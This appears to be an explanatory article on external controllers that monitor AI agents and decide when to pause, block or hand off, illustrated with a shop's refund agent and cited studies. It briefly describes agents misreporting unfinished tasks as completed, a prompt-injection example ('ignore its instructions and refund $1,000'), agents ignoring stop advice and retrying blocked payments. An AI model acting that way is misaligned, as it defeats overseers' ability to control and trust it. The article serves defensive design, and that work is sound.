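# External controllers that decide when an AI agent should pause or hand off

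## What an external controller is and why agents are given one

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps. It calls tools, such as a database query or a payment function, reads the results and chooses its next step. An external controller is a separate component that monitors the agent and decides whether it continues, stops, hands the task to another model or waits for a person. The controller can be a few lines of code that compare a sum of money with a limit, a small trained classifier or a second language model. Most agents in production have intervention points of this kind, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around language models. Some systems ask for approval before every consequential action, some let the agent act and then submit the result for review, and some let it run until a risk signal halts it.

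An online shop might have a customer-service agent that can read orders, answer messages and issue refunds. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, based on whether its effects are reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. It also recommends that a person step in when the agent has failed repeatedly, for instance to understand what the customer wants, or when it is about to do something sensitive or irreversible, such as authorising a large refund.

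### The parts of a controller

Suppose a customer writes that a €400 coffee machine arrived broken, and the agent prepares to issue a refund. Any controller that decides whether the agent should pause or hand off the case has four parts: a signal, a decision rule, an intervention and a receiver.

The signal is the number or verdict the controller uses to judge whether an agent is failing or about to do harm. For an agent that issues refunds for a shop, the signal could be the size of the refund, the number of failed attempts so far, or a classifier's estimate of the probability that the refund is correct.

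The decision rule turns the signal into a choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple one:

escalate if *p* < *τ*, or if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds *B*

Here *p* is the estimated probability of success, *τ* is the threshold and *B* is the sum the agent may spend on its own. With *τ* at 0.8 and *B* at €200, the coffee machine refund goes to a person even if the classifier estimates *p* at 0.95, and so does a €30 refund with *p* at 0.6. The shop also has to decide which actions count as irreversible, because money that has left the account is hard to get back and a strict reading would send every refund to a person.

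Building the signal and the rule separately makes the rule easier to change. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which signals from the conversation trigger a proposal to hand off to a person. A fixed policy, which tracks clarifications and requests for a person, then determines whether the handoff happens. A shop with this design can lower a limit in its policy from €200 to €100 without retraining anything.

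The intervention is the action the controller then takes, such as holding a payment, ending the run or sending the agent a message. These differ in force, since an agent can ignore a message. In *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a coding agent followed only 6.5% of a controller's suggestions to stop. An intervention can also keep an agent working. In the same paper, a customer-service controller withholds a transfer to a person while there are still checks to run and nothing prevents a fix.

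The receiver is whoever takes over from the agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists a person, an agent with more authority and an external workflow as possible receivers. In its design, the first agent stays suspended until the receiver answers. A human receiver could respond to the coffee-machine case in any of the three ways that *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes: supplying information that the agent lacks (the courier has already reported the damage), correcting its work (only the broken part qualifies) or taking control of the case.

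### Origins and present-day families

Machines could decline to make a decision long before language models existed. In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow, who worked on the automatic reading of printed characters, let the machine reject a character it could not read reliably. Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the 1970 paper with the version of the idea that assigns penalties to errors and rejections. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald (1991) applied similar reasoning to computation, under the name of metareasoning, and argued that a program should go on deliberating only while the expected improvement in its decision is worth the time. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes his program LookOut, which read a user's email, estimated the probability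 that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked or went ahead, depending on the expected benefits and drawbacks.

Four families of methods now address the same choice. Selective prediction, which descends directly from Chow's work, answers only when a confidence score passes a threshold. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) defines learning to defer as training a model both to predict and to decide when an outside expert should take the case. In a cascade, a cheaper model tries first, and a stronger one takes over if the result looks inadequate. A watchdog monitors an agent while it runs and can interrupt it. Coding agents often have a watchdog called a permission gate, which approves or blocks individual actions before they run. The data for a watchdog usually come from trajectories, the full sequences of an agent's messages,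 actions and tool results.

| Family | What it decides | When | Who takes over | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction | Whether to give the model's answer or abstain | Once per case, when there is a confidence score | Nobody in particular; often a person or a default procedure | Past answers marked right or wrong |
| Learning to defer | Whether the model or a given receiver would do better | Once per case, usually before an answer goes out | The person or model whose errors the rule has learned | Past cases with the correct answer and the receiver's own answer |
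| Cascade | Whether the cheaper model's result is good enough | Usually after the cheaper model's attempt | A stronger, more expensive model | Scored outputs of the cheaper model, and the cost of each model |
| Watchdog | Whether the agent may go on, or an action may run | Repeatedly, during the task | A person, another model, or nobody if the agent simply stops | Trajectories marked for failure or harm, or written rules |

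The choice of controller family can change the outcome for a customer. If the agent gets 20% of some type of warranty claim wrong and the supervisor gets 30% wrong, selective prediction may still send those claims to the supervisor, because it doesn't account for the supervisor's error rate. Learning to defer would compare the two rates and leave the claims with the agent, but it needs a set of claims that the supervisor has also judged. Some designs combine families. In Shaikh's *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a smaller model can hand over to a larger one, as in a cascade, but it can do so in the middle of an answer, when a watchdog would act.

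### The basic measures

Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 refund requests and gets 100 wrong. The controller stops 80 of the wrong refunds and 90 of the 900 right ones. Those 90 are false alarms, interventions on correct work, and the false-alarm rate is 90 in 900, or 10%. The 20 wrong refunds that went through are misses, and the miss rate is 20 in 100, or 20%. The agent now settles 830 cases alone and gets 20 of them wrong, an error rate of 2.4%, compared with 10% without the controller.

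The supervisor's workload depends on how often the agent is wrong as well as on these two rates. If a better agent gets only 10 requests in 1,000 wrong, a controller with the same rates stops 8 wrong refunds and 99 right ones, or about twelve false alarms for every wrong refund it stops.

Both rates change with the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the signal ranks a random failure above a random success. For example, suppose two wrong refunds have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong refund has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one correct refund, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

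Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 refunds it rates 80% likely to be right will be right. A well-calibrated signal can still be useless for separating right refunds from wrong ones. At a shop where 90% of refunds are right, a classifier that says 90% every time is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Calibration is also easier to fix than AUROC, because the shop can remap the scores using past outcomes, while a remapping that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't change the AUROC.

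All these figures hold for the cases the shop measured them on. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used for tuning and the cases the controller handles in use. If customers start sending AI-generated photographs of broken goods, the classifier may rate their claims as valid, and a controller that used to miss 20 of every 100 wrong refunds may miss 60, even though nobody has changed the threshold.

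### Why the decision sits outside the agent

One problem with the simpler design of letting the agent decide when to call the supervisor is that developers train agents to finish tasks. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took solvable software repairs and broke the working environment, for example by making the source files read-only. They then marked the step at which the tool results were enough to establish what was wrong. In runs where only outside help could restore progress, agents built on eight model configurations reached that step 98.6% of the time, after about 7.5 steps on average. The agents then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs ended only at the 80-step limit. Every unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected in these runs came after the agent had enough evidence to identify the fault.

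Agents are also often confidently wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate the chance that finished patches for 100 programming tasks were correct. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex when 35% of patches were correct, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro when 22% were, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5 when 27% were. The AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.58, so the estimates barely separated good patches from bad. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a November test of agents that carry out physical tasks, found the same problem in later models, which generally forecast near-complete success before they started and lowered the forecast only as the work went on.

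The reviewer in the patch study was a fresh instance of the same model that wrote the patch. An external controller that is simply a second copy of the model would also share much of its overconfidence. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) that separation still helps. They held an action fixed and changed only whether it appeared as the model's own output or in a new context, as material from a user. For code patches, the AUROC of the model's correctness ratings was 0.99 in the new context and 0.89 to 0.92 when the model rated what it had just written. The relevant result is the drop, since the 0.99 is not comparable with the figures from Kaddour and colleagues, who used a different set of tasks. In another setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed an attacker's planted instructions when the patch appeared as its own output.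 Khullar and colleagues also warn that tests on stored examples overstate how reliable such a monitor is in use, because the model is most lenient towards output it has just produced.

External controllers are also used because they are easier to audit, though this reason rests more on argument than on measurement. If one model reads the customer's message, picks the action and judges whether the action is safe, one manipulative message can corrupt all three steps. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a customer who orders the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. A rule that compares the amount with a limit does not read the message. The shop can run that rule over last year's refunds, count the misses and change the limit the same day, which it cannot do with a judgement made within the agent's reasoning. An external controller can also check whether the agent's own report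 is true. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which agents reported tasks as completed while the state of the system showed otherwise. A controller that reads the payment ledger would catch a refund that the agent reported but did not make.

### The case for self-assessment

The agent has advantages as its own judge. It has the whole conversation and its own reasoning in context, while a controller may get only the proposed action. Judging its own work also requires no second model call. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, an outside review cost $0.23 per patch, and $0.52 when the prompt told the reviewer to look for bugs.

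Training can greatly improve a model's self-assessment. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to state, before answering a question, whether they would solve it or delegate it. Prompting alone did not produce reliable decisions, but after reinforcement learning two of the models achieved macro F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.85 in mathematics. Macro F1 weighs both kinds of decision equally and reaches 1 when all are right. Separate adapters and probes, which left the solving model unchanged, scored 0.62 to 0.73. In one such setting, the assessment took about 151 tokens (word fragments) per question. These tests used single questions, whereas an agent's task can go wrong at any of dozens of steps.

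Researchers disagree on whether a model knows anything about its own reliability that an outsider cannot find out. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B did. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal states and at first found no consistent advantage in using a model's own states over another model's. But models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so one model's states can stand in for another's. On questions where the models differed, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for factual knowledge and none for mathematics. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help to predict its behaviour better than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. This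 also suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, although predicting behaviour is not the same as predicting errors. On this evidence, the refund agent's self-knowledge might help a little in judging whether it has recalled a warranty period correctly, and hardly at all in judging whether it has worked out a partial refund correctly.

Asking for help at the right moment is a separate skill from solving the task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removes or obscures several pieces of information in each of 300 tasks and gives agents a tool for asking a person. On database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of tasks with full information and 39.3% when it had to ask, while GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded well-aimed questions improved a smaller model's questions and pass rate,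 so training may reduce this weakness.

Sometimes an agent needs little more than a way to stop. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for escalating to a person, the share of runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Qwen3-Coder-30B mostly ignored the tool, asking for outside help in only 19.7% of the runs that needed it, so they added an external monitor that recognised patterns of failure and appended a reminder. On new tasks, the escalation rate rose from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the rate of successful repairs after the agent received help rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. They tested the monitor only on that model, and it could remind the agent but not stop it.

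An external controller can also use the agent's own judgement. The refund agent can state its probability of being right, and the shop can take that number as one signal among several, recalibrate it against past refunds and apply a limit that the agent cannot change. If Shaikh's analysis is right, recalibration deserves most of the effort, because the calibration error of the success estimate bounds the excess cost of a hand-off rule, and confidently wrong estimates are the main way such a rule fails. However, recalibration requires past runs with known outcomes, which a shop that has just launched its agent does not yet have.

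## Choosing where the controller sits and what it may do

Even before it has any past runs, the shop can choose among four places for the controller: a router before the task, a gate before each action, a monitor across the trajectory, or a verifier after the output. A controller that acts later has more information to judge from but can prevent less.

### The four positions

A router reads the customer's request before the agent starts. It can keep a case from reaching the agent, so there are no agent actions to undo. But it uses only the request and the customer's account, so it can't catch later mistakes, such as the agent misreading the warranty. It delays each request by the time needed for one classification. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* describes a customer-service system in which a language model assigns each message to one of seven types. The system can then end requests that company policy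 rules out before looking up an answer.

A gate receives the exact action the agent proposes, such as a refund of €400 to a particular card, and can stop it before it has any effect. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review are gates for coding agents. Every action waits for the gate's decision. A gate that applies written rules can decide within milliseconds, while one that uses a language model adds a model call to each action. A gate that checks one action at a time also misses harm that builds up over several. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that retrieves a sensitive document, summarises it and sends the summary to someone outside the company. Company policy may allow each step by itself, so the gate needs a record of the session to detect the combination.

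A monitor follows the whole trajectory, so it can detect loops and lack of progress that no single action reveals. It can run alongside the agent without delaying it, but it acts late. *Learn then Bet* (2026) tests a monitor that ends a run when the evidence of failure passes a threshold. It stops the agent before the next model call, after the tool calls that triggered the stop have already run, and it can't act before step 50. Such a monitor can save computation on long runs, but it would be too late to stop a refund agent that pays out at step 8.

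A verifier has the finished output and the full record of how the agent produced it. It can withhold a wrong answer or order another attempt, but it can't prevent actions the agent has already taken. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tests a rule-based check that took a median of 7 microseconds per run, compared with 3.6 seconds of model time. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the check withheld the answer on 33.5% of tasks, and the share of wrong answers fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. However, in a control run without the check, the agent got only 100 of the 186 withheld tasks wrong, while withholding the same number at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. Variation between runs explains part of the shortfall, but the comparison gives no evidence that the check was better than chance at identifying wrong answers.

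The five-plane architecture divides the same path more finely, into seven points from forming a plan to sealing the audit record. The fifth point, where the tool call leaves the system, is the last where a controller can stop an action instead of compensating for it afterwards. This gives the shop a reason to put a gate on refunds and messages to customers, and to leave searches and drafts to a monitor.

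### Six interventions

A controller that steps in can do six things. The right choice depends mainly on whether anyone can reverse the action.

| Intervention | What the controller does | If the action is reversible | If the action is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Adds a message to the agent's context | Often enough for a wasted search or a poor draft | Too weak alone, because the agent can go ahead anyway |
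| Block and let the agent retry | Refuses the action and returns a reason | Useful when there is another way to do the job | Works if the refusal comes before the action |
| Roll back | Restores an earlier state and undoes later changes | The natural repair | Not available |
| Reroute | Gives the task to another model or workflow | Suits a task beyond the agent's ability | Must happen first, and the new receiver needs the same gate |
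| Pause for approval | Holds the action until a person answers | Often costs more time than undoing a mistake | The usual choice when the stakes are high |
| Terminate | Ends the run | Suits loops and hopeless attempts | Prevents further harm but may leave the job half done |

Many actions are only partly reversible. The shop can fully undo a stock reservation by cancelling it, but to take back a refund it must charge the customer again, which may fail, and it can't unsend an email. The five-plane architecture therefore requires whoever writes the policy to classify each action as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and to authorise the non-compensable ones explicitly. To roll back, the system must have saved a checkpoint before the action and have an inverse for every change since. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that software can't simply cancel a physical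 change, so a rollback in robotics has to bring the robot and its surroundings back to a safe state.

Repeated blocking can trap an agent that keeps proposing the same thing. LivePlan, the monitor for coding agents in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), therefore blocks an agent at most five times in a row. *AgentTether* (2026) spaces out its interventions, and its thresholds for drift from the task are strictest for destructive actions and loosest for gathering information. A cap like LivePlan's is reasonable for code edits. For a payment, the controller should send the sixth attempt to a person or end the run, since otherwise the agent could get a blocked payment through by retrying.

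A rule that ends long runs can stop work that is going well. The controller in *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) had such a rule, but its developers switched it off after data from the controller's use showed that tasks of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time. Stopping a run partway can also leave a customer with a message promising a refund that the agent never issued. Milder mid-task corrections can do harm too.

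### Advice and enforcement

A warning is advisory because the agent decides whether to follow it. When an agent has taken, say, 14 exploratory steps without progress, the controller in *Your Agent Has a Genome* adds a message of only 50 to 100 tokens telling it to stop and find a different strategy. An enforced intervention changes what runs, regardless of what the agent decides.

In an experiment from *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026), the paper that introduced Bellman language models, a coding agent followed only 6.5% of a controller's suggestions to stop. The agent worked on 20 issues in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, with three runs on each. Vatsa and Eiers had forecast that suggested stops would save 42.4% of the agent's tokens, but they saved 9.1%. When the controller carried out the stops itself, token use fell by 36.5%, with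 a success rate of 40.0% compared with 43.3%. The 95% interval for this difference runs from a loss of 18.3 points to a gain of 10.0, so the experiment can't rule out a serious loss of quality. More than half of the saving came from 12 runs that were abandoned at the first step, and the experiment doesn't establish that the enforced stops came at the right time.

Advice can work better when it is specific. In another test, Vatsa and Eiers had Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, help simulated customers with faulty phones. It solved 31 of 114 tasks alone, 69 with a checklist of what to do in its prompt, and 99 when the checklist also gave the exact wording of every message. When a controller carried out the same policy and called the model only for turns the policy didn't cover, the pair solved 102. The bigger difference was in the number of model calls, which was 4.9 per conversation with the controller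 and 19 to 23 with the checklists.

A single enforced rule can also help. An earlier controller that only blocked premature transfers to a person raised the model's success rate by 11.8 points on the benchmark's 114 standard tasks. The later design blocks a transfer at most three times per conversation and then lets it through, which carries little risk because a person takes over. For the refund agent, written advice may be enough to improve how it questions customers, but a limit on payments needs enforcement.

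### From permit to payment in Faramesh

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate with three outcomes: permit, defer and deny. The gate would handle the €400 coffee machine refund as follows.

1. The agent proposes the refund. The gate rewrites the proposal in a standard form that records who is acting, the operation, the order, the amount and how far the effects reach. It discards the agent's reasons. Proposals that differ only in wording or in the order of their fields become identical and get the same hash, a short digital fingerprint.
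2. The gate computes *d* = Eval(*A*, *P*, *S*). Here *A* is the standardised action, *P* is the policy and *S* is the state of the system, including the day's refund total and any approvals.
3. The shop's policy requires approval above €200 and *S* contains none, so *d* is "defer". The gate stores the action and waits. With "deny" the refund would end here.
4. A supervisor approves. The approval does not release the money; it becomes part of *S*.
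5. The gate computes Eval again with the new state. If the result is now "permit", it issues a signed permit tied to the hash, and the payment system pays only when it receives that permit.

The fresh evaluation matters because the situation may have changed while the request waited for the supervisor. If another agent has refunded the same order in the meantime, the gate can return "deny" despite the approval. In Fatmi's example, the gate first defers an email, then denies it once the policy has become stricter or the state has changed. Fatmi's main reason for the fresh evaluation is consistency. If an approval ran the action directly, it would create a second route to the payment system that bypassed the policy. With one route, an auditor can reproduce any decision from the recorded *A*, *P* and *S*. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) demonstrates a similar safeguard with an agent that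 responds to computer incidents. The safeguard blocked a destructive repair whether the approval was missing or out of date.

On a single workstation, Fatmi measured a median decision time of 2.24 milliseconds, with 95% of decisions taking less than 9.61 milliseconds. When 64 parallel processes submitted the same action a million times, the action never ran more than once, which is useful for refunds. The tests did not check whether a policy permits the right refunds.

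The five-plane architecture gives a person who receives a case more options than Faramesh does. Its reasoning plane makes each decision, and four other planes carry it out through the company's existing controls on networks, identities, devices and data. The reasoning plane can pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer or roll back. After an escalation, the agent waits for an answer, which is again one of these six. The supervisor could modify the refund to €60 for a replacement part, or narrow the agent's permissions to this one order. In Faramesh, the supervisor can only approve or reject the proposed action. A €60 refund would be a new action with a new hash and would need its own evaluation. Faramesh's decisions are easier to reproduce, but the five-plane design suits cases where the agent's proposal is nearly right.

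### When the controller fails or nobody answers

A controller can crash, time out or lose its connection, so its designer has to decide in advance whether the agent's actions then run unchecked (failing open) or do not run (failing closed). Faramesh fails closed, because the payment system refuses any refund without a permit, no matter why the permit is missing. In 200 tests with a timeout or an emergency stop, the result was always "deny" or "defer". Fatmi argues that filters on an agent's output fail open, because anything they miss still runs.

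Failing closed protects the shop only if every route to the payment system requires a permit. All 10,000 of Fatmi's attempts to call a tool directly failed. Even so, about 7 in 10,000 execution attempts in normal operation counted as lacking a valid permit. Fatmi attributes these to faults and malformed requests from the test program.

When a controller fails closed, no customer gets a refund during an outage. Blocking an action can also do harm, for example when an order made with a stolen card isn't cancelled before the parcel leaves. The five-plane architecture fails closed for any control that must finish before the action. But it lets a policy move slower controls, such as detailed data checks, to after the action, with a rollback if they fail. This amounts to failing open with a rollback, so it suits only reversible actions.

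A supervisor who never answers creates the same problem. In Faramesh, a deferred action that times out still can't run without a permit. The five-plane "pause" resumes the agent when its time limit expires, so a shop that used it to wait for approval could pay a refund without getting that approval. "Escalate" has no stated deadline, which protects the money but can leave the customer waiting indefinitely. "Defer" has a deadline, after which the system evaluates the case again and may escalate it. For a large refund, the safest arrangement would be to escalate with a deadline and, if nobody answers by then, refuse the refund and notify the customer.

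### The Simplex architecture

Refusing an action is usually a safe fallback for a shop, but an aircraft can't stop mid-flight, so it needs something that can take over. Lui Sha described a general solution, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper on using simplicity to control complexity. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which controller is in charge.

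Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but can't do the same for a fast one. They run the fast program with a time limit, through an interface that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change any. A quick check then shows whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

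It may be impossible to check in flight whether a command is correct, so the monitor uses an easier test: whether the aircraft would still be within its stability margin after the command. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows the rest. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws. The normal controller should stay within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

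The monitor has to switch to the safe controller before the system reaches its limit. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, compares this to a car approaching a wall. A car moving at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so the monitor must act at least 40 metres from the wall. In general, the monitor must switch while the system is in the recovery region, the set of states from which the safe controller can reach its target without breaking a limit. For systems that linear equations describe well, engineers can represent this region as an ellipsoid, *x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ 1, where *x* is the system's state. They choose the matrix *P* so that *x*ᵀ*Px* keeps falling under the safe controller, which means a state inside the ellipsoid stays inside. They then look for the largest such ellipsoid that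 fits within the limits.

The shop can apply the same reasoning to a daily refund limit of €5,000. If ten agents may each have a €200 refund in progress that the ledger doesn't yet show, the controller has to stop new refunds when the ledger reaches €3,000.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the safe controller doesn't have to do everything the advanced one does. For the shop, a form that records the complaint would be enough. Sometimes stopping is enough. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, Crenshaw (2008) applied Simplex to a laboratory where computer-controlled cars had been colliding, and made the cars stop whenever their location was too uncertain. *GURU* (2026) applies Simplex to AI agents in engineering and operations, with validated solvers as the fallback and a rules engine that decides when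 to use them.

Simplex is also meant to let developers replace the AI model without repeating the safety argument, because the argument rests on the gate and the fallback. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that a widely used way of certifying such systems loses this advantage. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) leaves open how to adapt Simplex to language-model agents, whose failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored protocols rather than from broken hardware. The shop can calculate a recovery region for its refund limit, but not for a conversation in which the agent has misunderstood the customer. In that conversation, the controller depends on a signal that the agent is failing.

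## Choosing a signal that the agent is failing

A refund agent that has misunderstood a customer can still make valid tool calls and write fluent replies, so each step may look correct. The shop can look for evidence of failure in the model's token probabilities, its repeated answers, its stated confidence, its internal activations, the log of its steps, a second model's verdict or the results its tools returned. The choice depends first on which of these the shop can access. A shop that uses a model through an API can always read the text and tool results, can sometimes get the token probabilities, and normally can't get the activations.

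### Signals from the model itself

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. The simplest confidence score is the average log-probability of the tokens it chose. The lowest probability in the answer is an alternative that picks out the weakest point. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the candidates:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

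Suppose the agent is about to name its next tool. If it gives "refund" a probability of 0.98 and "replace" 0.02, the entropy is 0.10 (with natural logarithms). If it gives each 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the signal takes almost no extra computation where the provider exposes them. However, entropy also rises when the model splits probability between two words for the same thing, such as "refund" and "reimburse".

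The controller can have the model answer the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. Self-consistency is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. If three of five samples propose a full refund, in whatever words, and two propose €60 for a replacement part, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and the entropy is 0.67 nats. If all five propose a full refund, the entropy is 0. Both measures need only the model's text output, but sampling several answers takes several times as much compute, and the controller has to collect the proposals without carrying them out.

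The extra samples may add little. In their work on self-assessment, Yang and colleagues also used these signals to decide whether Qwen3-4B should solve a mathematics problem or delegate it. The lowest token probability in one answer gave a macro F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.78 for self-consistency over five answers and 0.75 for semantic entropy over five. None of these signals can detect a mistake that the model makes confidently every time.

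Any model can state its confidence in a few tokens, but the quality of the estimate depends on when and how the model is asked. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, even though the reviewer had more information. The differences were not always significant. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs gave the best calibration. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports overconfidence with all three prompting methods it compares, and recommends using such scores only to rank cases until they are recalibrated.

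A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. A linear probe computes *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *w* and *b* are learned from past successes and failures, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Running a probe takes very little compute, but it requires access to the model's weights, and each change to the model requires training a new probe. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, uses only behaviour that an outsider can observe, but accepts that activations are the better signal for anyone who has the weights.

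### Why confidence in one answer doesn't carry over to a long task

Suppose an agent must get all ten steps of a refund right, and it gets each step right 95% of the time. If errors are independent, the task succeeds 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. If all the errors fall in the same 5% of runs, it succeeds 95% of the time, and if no run contains more than one error, it succeeds 50% of the time. A stated confidence of 95% per step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases, so it only narrows the success rate of the whole task to between 50% and 95%.

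*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally and then measures it on agents built on four models, with up to 50 steps per task. Errors at different steps were linked. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs, so it is better to check calibration separately at, say, steps 5, 10 and 20.

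Tools add errors that the model's own uncertainty doesn't reflect, and they can change how confident it is. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, without tools, with a tool it was prompted to use, and with a tool it was trained to use through reinforcement learning. They averaged its stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three conditions. On HotpotQA, which asks factual questions, average confidence was 0.86 without tools, 0.91 with prompted search and 0.97 after training with search. On problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, where the tool was a code interpreter, it instead fell from 0.97 to 0.92 and then 0.87.

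Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools, because search returns noisy text while running code gives definite feedback. But the questions also differed, so their subject may explain part of the gap. A confidence of 0.87 is still far too high for wrong answers. The result is a reason to discount high confidence from the refund agent after it searches the warranty documents. Xuan and colleagues also cut calibration error by up to 68% by rewarding accurate confidence during training, but only a shop that can train its model can do this.

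An early mistake can also make the later steps look better than they are. If the agent opens the wrong customer's order at step 2, every later lookup returns consistent data about the wrong coffee machine, and the model may assign high probability to its final answer. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) therefore used token probabilities from the whole run. They computed 48 features, such as how confidence changed between steps and how much it varied within a step, and fitted a logistic regression to past successes and failures.

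They tested this on eight benchmarks and measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed success rates after grouping similar predictions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.454 and an AUROC of 0.593. Token probability at the last step did about as well, with 0.424 and 0.614, and the best version of the regression reached 0.102 and 0.706. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has the hardest questions, the regression was much better calibrated than stated confidence, with an error of 0.031 instead of 0.656, but it was only slightly better at separating good runs from bad, with an AUROC of 0.644 instead of 0.614.

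The repair doesn't always carry over to new tasks. A regression fitted on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, had an AUROC of 0.645 on Humanity's Last Exam, as good as one fitted on the exam itself, but its calibration error was 0.504. The shop would have to recalibrate the score on its own past refunds. It might not need many, since the regression was already stable with 100 to 400 runs on one benchmark.

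### Step telemetry and the CUSUM statistic

Step telemetry is a log of which tools the agent called and with what arguments, which calls failed, how often the agent retried and how long each step took. Collecting it requires no access to the model. The simplest rules count events, and might raise an alarm after three identical calls in a row or five tool errors. These rules catch loops, but an agent that drifts slowly away from its task may never trigger them.

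The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard statistic for detecting slow drift:

*S_t* = max(0, *S_{t−1}* + *z_t* − *k*), with *S₀* = 0

Here *z_t* is how many standard deviations step *t* is from the average of healthy runs, and *k* is an allowance subtracted at every step. In a healthy run *z* averages zero, so the allowance keeps pulling the sum back to zero. When many steps are slightly unusual in the same direction, the sum grows until it reaches the threshold.

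Suppose the shop measures how closely each step relates to the customer's request, and *z* is how far that measure falls below normal. The shop sets *k* at 0.5 and the alarm threshold for the sum at 4. A rule that looked at single steps would raise an alarm at *z* = 3.

| Step | *z* | *z* − *k* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
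| 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.3 |

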